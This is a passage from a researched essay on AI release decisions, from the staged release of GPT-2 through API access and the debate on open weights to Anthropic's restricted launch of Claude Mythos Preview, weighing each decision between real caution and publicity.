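The finding therefore has several possible explanations. The full model may never have been much use to propagandists, in which case withholding it was needless. Or they may have wanted it and been unable to get it, in which case the delay worked. Some may also have used the smaller models, or the Brown students' copy, without anyone noticing. OpenAI could not have expected the nine months of reports to be complete, so they do not settle which explanation is true. A year without reported misuse after November would not have settled it either, for the same reason.

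### From propaganda to spam

In July Vincent had published *Endless AI-generated spam risks clogging up Google's search results*. The article noted that experts had warned of political disinformation, then proposed another target that was "equally plausible and potentially more lucrative": marketers could fill the web with cheap pages full of keywords to rank highly in Google's results. In his February article, Vincent had worried about trolls and state propagandists.

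Its main example was a blog by Fractl, a marketing agency, which had used Grover to write every post. One post recommended Instagram filters that do not exist and quoted the communications director of a magazine called National Recording Technician. Kristin Tynski, a partner at Fractl, predicted "a massive tsunami of computer-generated content across every niche imaginable". Mike Blumenthal, a search consultant, said the economic reason was that the technology could drive the cost of producing such pages "way down". Tynski compared it to "article spinning", an older trick of using software to replace words in an existing article so that it looks original. Search engines were eventually able to filter out spun articles.

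Vincent had no case of a real spammer using a language model, only a demonstration by an agency that stood to gain from the attention. For balance, he cited Rowan Zellers, one of Grover's creators, who thought undetectable articles were still a long way off and whose team could recognise Grover's output with 92% accuracy. Vincent added, without giving figures, that even highly accurate detectors make a sizeable number of mistakes at the scale of the internet.

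No surge in AI-generated text was visible in 2019. Prommawin and Nguyen (2020), in Google's webspam report for 2019, say the company reduced the impact of automatically generated and copied spam by more than 60% that year. Seven years later, the volume that Tynski predicted has arrived. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four web pages open to automated collection contained text that AI had written or edited, and that the share is growing faster each year. Chavda (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reports a lower figure from the Pew Research Center, which found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing in one in ten of 10,000 randomly sampled pages. Pew's share was above a third among pages published since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to Constantin (2026), in *Pew says 10% of the web now shows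 signs of AI authorship*.

These studies also depend on detectors, so they have the same false-alarm problem. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human-written pages will classify 5% of the web as synthetic even if none of it is. *The uneven rise* corrects for such errors. Without the correction, its detector found substantially more AI text in the years before commercial language models existed.

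Both studies count AI text, a much wider category than spam. A shop owner who asks a chatbot to tidy up a page of opening hours adds to the total. Tynski had told Vincent that the problem would be "solved" if machine-written pages became as useful as human ones. So the July article was right about the quantity of AI text, but it is still unclear how much of it is junk.

### Influence operations, and what counts as misuse

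The political misuse that OpenAI feared in 2019 has also appeared, with later models. OpenAI reported in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group had generated social media comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. This is the astroturfing that Zelikman had predicted. OpenAI does, however, have a commercial interest in the debate over data centres.

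In October OpenAI reported a Russian and an Iranian operation in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. The Iranian operation planted articles under the names of invented journalists and posted comments in bulk. The Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, but that much of what the centre published seemed to be genuine research by local employees who did not know whom they were working for. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026), published by NPR, adds that the operators also used the chatbot for office work, such as writing updates for their bosses. This partly supports Rao's doubt that a shortage of prose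 was holding propagandists back.

OpenAI could document these cases because ChatGPT runs on its own servers. It reported many cases of misuse in 2026 and none in 2019 partly because it could see more of how people were using its models.

Whether the warnings of 2019 came true also depends on what counts as misuse. In March 2023, Vincent quoted the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan in *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. They wrote that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use of language models, yet "there don't seem to be any documented cases." Vincent explained in brackets that they excluded students who cheated, websites overrun by AI spam and error-filled AI journalism, because nobody intended these to cause harm.

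OpenAI's February 2019 list of malicious uses put spam in the same item as phishing. Kapoor and Narayanan knew of the spam sites but excluded them. When they wrote, the warning had therefore started to come true by OpenAI's definition, but not by theirs. OpenAI has since reported operations of the kind that would count under their definition.

Their distinction usefully separates a propaganda ministry from a lazy publisher, but it works badly for fake news. In his July 2019 article, Vincent noted that most people who make fake news say they do it for the advertising revenue, and that this "doesn't stop it being politically damaging". A test based on intent would classify such fake news as spam, even when it did political damage.

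## How GPT-2 figured in later decisions about releasing AI models

In early March 2019, less than a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI co-hosted a dinner with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil-society groups. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary company and had to decide whether to publish an invention that people could misuse, such as a program that finds security flaws in software. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley write in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 inspired the event.

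The organisers surveyed 20 AI researchers afterwards. Some thought openness was still best in almost all cases, some favoured a review before publication, and others wanted to share risky work only within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field restricted publication, it should adopt common rules instead of leaving each organisation to write its own.

In a process that GPT-2 had helped to start, the Partnership later drew up questions for researchers to ask themselves before publishing, such as why they might regret it a year later. In September 2019 Salesforce consulted the Partnership before publishing CTRL, a language model slightly larger than the one OpenAI was still withholding. The consultation helped Salesforce justify ignoring OpenAI's schedule, and its paper described it as a review by experts who drew on values "from across society". But according to Shevlane in *The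 Artefacts of Intelligence*, the Partnership's staff supplied the questions but did not recommend publication, and Salesforce kept its answers confidential.

### Who followed OpenAI

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, based on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021, Toby Shevlane calls the staged release "a partial success". It was four to seven months before a malicious user could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2, and several developers held back models of their own.

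| Developer | What it withheld | Reason, and who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Any model bigger than those OpenAI had released | To align itself with OpenAI (its own blog) |
| AI21 Labs | Its GPT-2-style model, in line with OpenAI's schedule | Respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the risks (its own blog) |
| Grover's creators | Their largest text generators, until September 2019 | Some other researchers thought them dangerous (the lead author) |
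| Nvidia | The weights of an 8.3-billion-parameter model, but not the code | To avoid bad press (an OpenAI employee) |
| Microsoft | The weights of a 17-billion-parameter model | Concern about the risks of text generation (the same OpenAI employee) |
| Google | The weights of a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot | Safety and bias (its own blog) |

OpenAI's policy most clearly influenced Hugging Face and AI21, which both named it as their reason. AI21 followed the policy even though it thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news. The explanations for Nvidia and Microsoft are weaker because they come from an OpenAI employee, and OpenAI would have liked to be seen as starting a trend. Google did not mention GPT-2 in its stated reason.

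The OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, thought publicity had changed other companies' incentives, because OpenAI had made "a loud enough noise" about the dangers that companies found it harder to present a new AI system as purely good news. If Cameron is right, the coverage that critics called hype also produced some of the restraint. Vincent's articles were part of that coverage, but there is no evidence that the articles by themselves influenced any developer's decision.

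Connor Leahy, the Munich undergraduate, was still inclined to publish his copy of GPT-2 after Jack Clark called him and described how propagandists might use it. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told him that GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but that AI labs needed to get used to being cautious before they built something more dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once, because he did not want to become famous for breaking the norm.

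Shevlane also found that OpenAI's restrictions had helped to produce some of the copies. Grover's creators and the Brown students started building their own models after failing to get the access to GPT-2 that they wanted. Google provided computing for both projects, and one of the students thought Google had a commercial motive, because models of this kind were for a while easiest to train on its chips. This strengthens the case for giving researchers the full model early, since that would have removed one reason for copying it.

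The interviews also bear on the charge that OpenAI used the danger as an excuse for publicity. Cameron recalled colleagues becoming more worried as the model improved, and being told not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. He also called withholding it "a symbolic thing", a chance to depart from the default of publishing everything. When a Google blog post in January 2019 listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar technique, Cameron reacted by saying "We should try and frame this." People at OpenAI were apparently both frightened and keen to lead the debate. These recollections come from people with a reputation to protect, but an employee inventing a flattering story would probably have left out the wish to lead the debate.

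### From staged release to API access

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. This time OpenAI kept the weights private and in June began offering access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends text to OpenAI's servers, which run the model and send back a continuation.

OpenAI could choose when to publish each GPT-2 model, but it lost control of each one once it was published. Through the API, it could read what users sent and received, charge them for access, and cut off anyone who broke its rules. It could also admit a few users at first and more later, so it no longer needed a series of smaller models to slow the release.

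OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over publishing the weights: it would bring in revenue, few organisations could afford to run such large models, and the company could respond to unforeseen misuse, whereas it could not adjust access to a model it had already published. Its FAQ included a question about what it would do about misuse, "given what you've previously said about GPT-2". OpenAI replied that malicious use is hard to prevent once a model is public, and that it would review each application before launch and end access for spam, astroturfing and deliberate deception.

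GPT-2 influenced this decision. Another OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the API was "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". But there were other causes. According to Cameron, the API began in early 2020 as a tool for OpenAI's own researchers, and others in the company soon saw that they could sell it. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and a product would show that the lab could make money.

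An API gives its owner control only while users have no good alternative. One of the Brown students thought someone could train a model like GPT-2 for under $10,000 if they were willing to wait more than a month. GPT-3 required over a hundred times as much computing as GPT-2. When Shevlane wrote in February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had published an equivalent. He attributes most of this difference from GPT-2 to cost.

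Academics got more from the API than they had from staged release, because OpenAI could let them query the model without trusting them with a copy. But they could not examine the weights, and OpenAI still chose who got access. By September 2020, tens of thousands of people had applied to its academic programme, and it was admitting very few.

In March 2024 OpenAI recounted this history to the US government, which was considering its policy on models with public weights. OpenAI (2024) said the API approach had let it and Microsoft identify and stop state-backed hackers who were using its models. It also said it had become confident enough to publish GPT-2 in full because it had seen no significant misuse. That explanation is incomplete, since Cameron told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision.

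OpenAI was still using staged release in 2021, when it applied the method to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. An employee told Shevlane that it did so for "basically the same reasons as GPT-2". The caution proved useful, because people found they could use CLIP to steer programs that generate images, a use OpenAI had not given much thought to.

### Vincent's articles of March 2023

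Vincent returned to the question of openness when Meta's language model LLaMA leaked. Meta had offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. A week after it began taking requests, somebody posted them on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Like OpenAI, Meta had chosen who could use its model, but it could not take the leaked weights back. Meta said that a version small enough to run on a single high-end graphics processor outperformed GPT-3 on many tests. If so, size no longer kept people from running a leaked model as good as GPT-3.

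Writing for The Verge, Vincent divided the field into "openers" and "closers". Openers believe that people find weaknesses and build safeguards only by testing models widely, and that secrecy concentrates power in a few companies. Closers think that testing in public becomes more dangerous as models improve, and that only closed institutions can examine them properly. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit lab EleutherAI, wanted research to be accessible but thought the leak would make companies less willing to share models with academics, a point that fits neither camp.

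Vincent admitted that the division was an oversimplification. Its main weakness is his claim that both sides want the same thing, more good uses of AI and fewer bad ones. A company may also keep a model closed to protect its business, a motive Vincent covered in his article on GPT-4 later that month.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 with a 98-page paper that did not disclose the model's size, training data or training methods. In *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent asked Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, why. Sutskever cited competition and safety, but said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Vincent then asked why OpenAI had changed its approach since 2015, when its founders had promised to collaborate freely. "We were wrong," Sutskever replied. "Flat out, we were wrong." He expected AI to become so powerful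 that publishing it would make no sense.

Many of the complaints resembled those of 2019. Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic AI told Vincent that people could not judge where GPT-4 would fail without knowing what was in its training data, and Sutskever conceded that wider study would help. In 2019 OpenAI had explained how it built GPT-2 but withheld the finished model, whereas in 2023 paying customers could use GPT-4 but outsiders knew very little about how it was made. The EFF had warned in 2019 that companies already had commercial reasons for secrecy, and Sutskever now openly put those reasons first.

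The articles also discussed whether OpenAI should be the one to decide, a question Vincent had barely covered in 2019, when his sources argued about whether its decision was right. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, doubted that the company should decide. She thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details, but worried about the concentration of power and wanted independent bodies to help judge which models were safe to release.

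Surprisingly, neither article mentions GPT-2. Vincent contrasted the secrecy around GPT-4 with OpenAI's 2015 promises, but didn't tell readers that OpenAI had publicly departed from them in 2019 or that he had covered it. Sutskever also co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

OpenAI partly changed course again in 2025, and one reason was competition, which two years earlier had been Sutskever's main reason for secrecy. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in January that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead and that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks thought that public weights would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or its API. In August OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first language models with public weights since GPT-2.

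### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software security flaws, one of the cases the guests at the 2019 dinner had rehearsed. Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

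Anthropic offered much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had. OpenAI's announcement contained samples of GPT-2's writing and a list of hypothetical misuses. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model produced working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks.

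Anthropic chose these examples, and it kept most of the flaws secret because nobody had fixed them yet. But Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* also reports an independent test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had early access. The model succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, though the institute cautioned that its test systems had almost no defences. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

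The delay also had a clearer purpose than in 2019. The EFF's objection to the comparison with computer security did not apply, because Mythos Preview threatened software itself. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) therefore called the limited release "exactly the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers have long urged", though with reservations. The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by 22 May. People could not check and repair the flaws as fast as the model found them, so even a useful delay might be too short.

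### Publicity or caution, again

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had tested the model with an important protection, sandboxing, turned off. He also thought the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors, and that models with public weights could already do a fair amount of the same work under simplified conditions.

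The last objection resembles one Zachary Lipton made in 2019, that other labs would soon match GPT-2. The prospect of others catching up weakens the case for withholding Mythos Preview but makes the danger more urgent. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated that models with public weights would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. He thought this made Anthropic's programme "really necessary".

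The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defended the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz", but expected that the caution was justified this time. He looked up the OpenBSD repair and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He also cited maintainers of Linux and of the widely used program curl, who had no part in the announcement and were suddenly receiving many good bug reports written by AI.

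On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered existing safeguards insufficient. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic now blocked answers in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and biology and, in most cases, had a weaker model respond instead. Vetted partners could use a separate version, Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had become more confident in its safeguards but admitted they might also block some harmless requests.

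In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus wrote that the same people had been repeating a publicity routine since 2019: "Scare, hype, release." Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had signed OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement before founding Anthropic with others. Marcus noted that Anthropic's valuation had risen after the April announcement. The company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before releasing Fable 5, so it had a strong financial reason to impress people.

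The charge is right about the incentive but does not show that the fear was false. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release models of this class once it had better safeguards, so the June release fit its stated plan. Anthropic also kept the weights, which allowed it to later suspend access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time, according to a company notice. OpenAI could not have done this with GPT-2 after November 2019. The weak point is that Anthropic itself judged when its safeguards were good enough, the arrangement Whittlestone had objected to in 2023.

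### Influence and resemblance

Commentators often overstated how unusual Anthropic's decision was. Scientific American wrote that no major developer had considered a system too dangerous for the public since GPT-2. But Shevlane records that Google, Microsoft and Facebook had all withheld models because of their risks, with less publicity. One was a Facebook poker program that could have helped people cheat online. Several writers also repeated the mistake of attributing the phrase "too dangerous to release" to OpenAI. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* puts it in quotation marks as OpenAI's words. The phrase doesn't appear in Anthropic's announcement either.

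None of the comparisons shows that GPT-2 led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Neither the announcement nor Willison's defence of it mentions GPT-2. The best evidence for a connection is that some of the same people were involved in both cases. Clark had explained the staged release to the US Congress in June 2019, and he probably learned something from it. But this is weaker evidence than there is for Hugging Face, AI21 and OpenAI, which all named GPT-2 or OpenAI's handling of it when explaining what they did.

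The Decoder argues that staged release never caught on and that developers instead added safeguards and then released their models. This is mostly right but overlooks the developers who copied OpenAI in 2019. Anthropic's method has more in common with the GPT-3 API than with the release of GPT-2. With GPT-2, OpenAI gave everyone the same models and made them wait for the larger ones, whereas Anthropic let different users do different things with its most capable models. In its 2024 comment to the US government, OpenAI had similarly suggested warning operators of critical infrastructure and limiting API access before widely releasing a model that posed severe risks. Anthropic made its arrangement more permanent in October 2026, with three tiers of access for security professionals.
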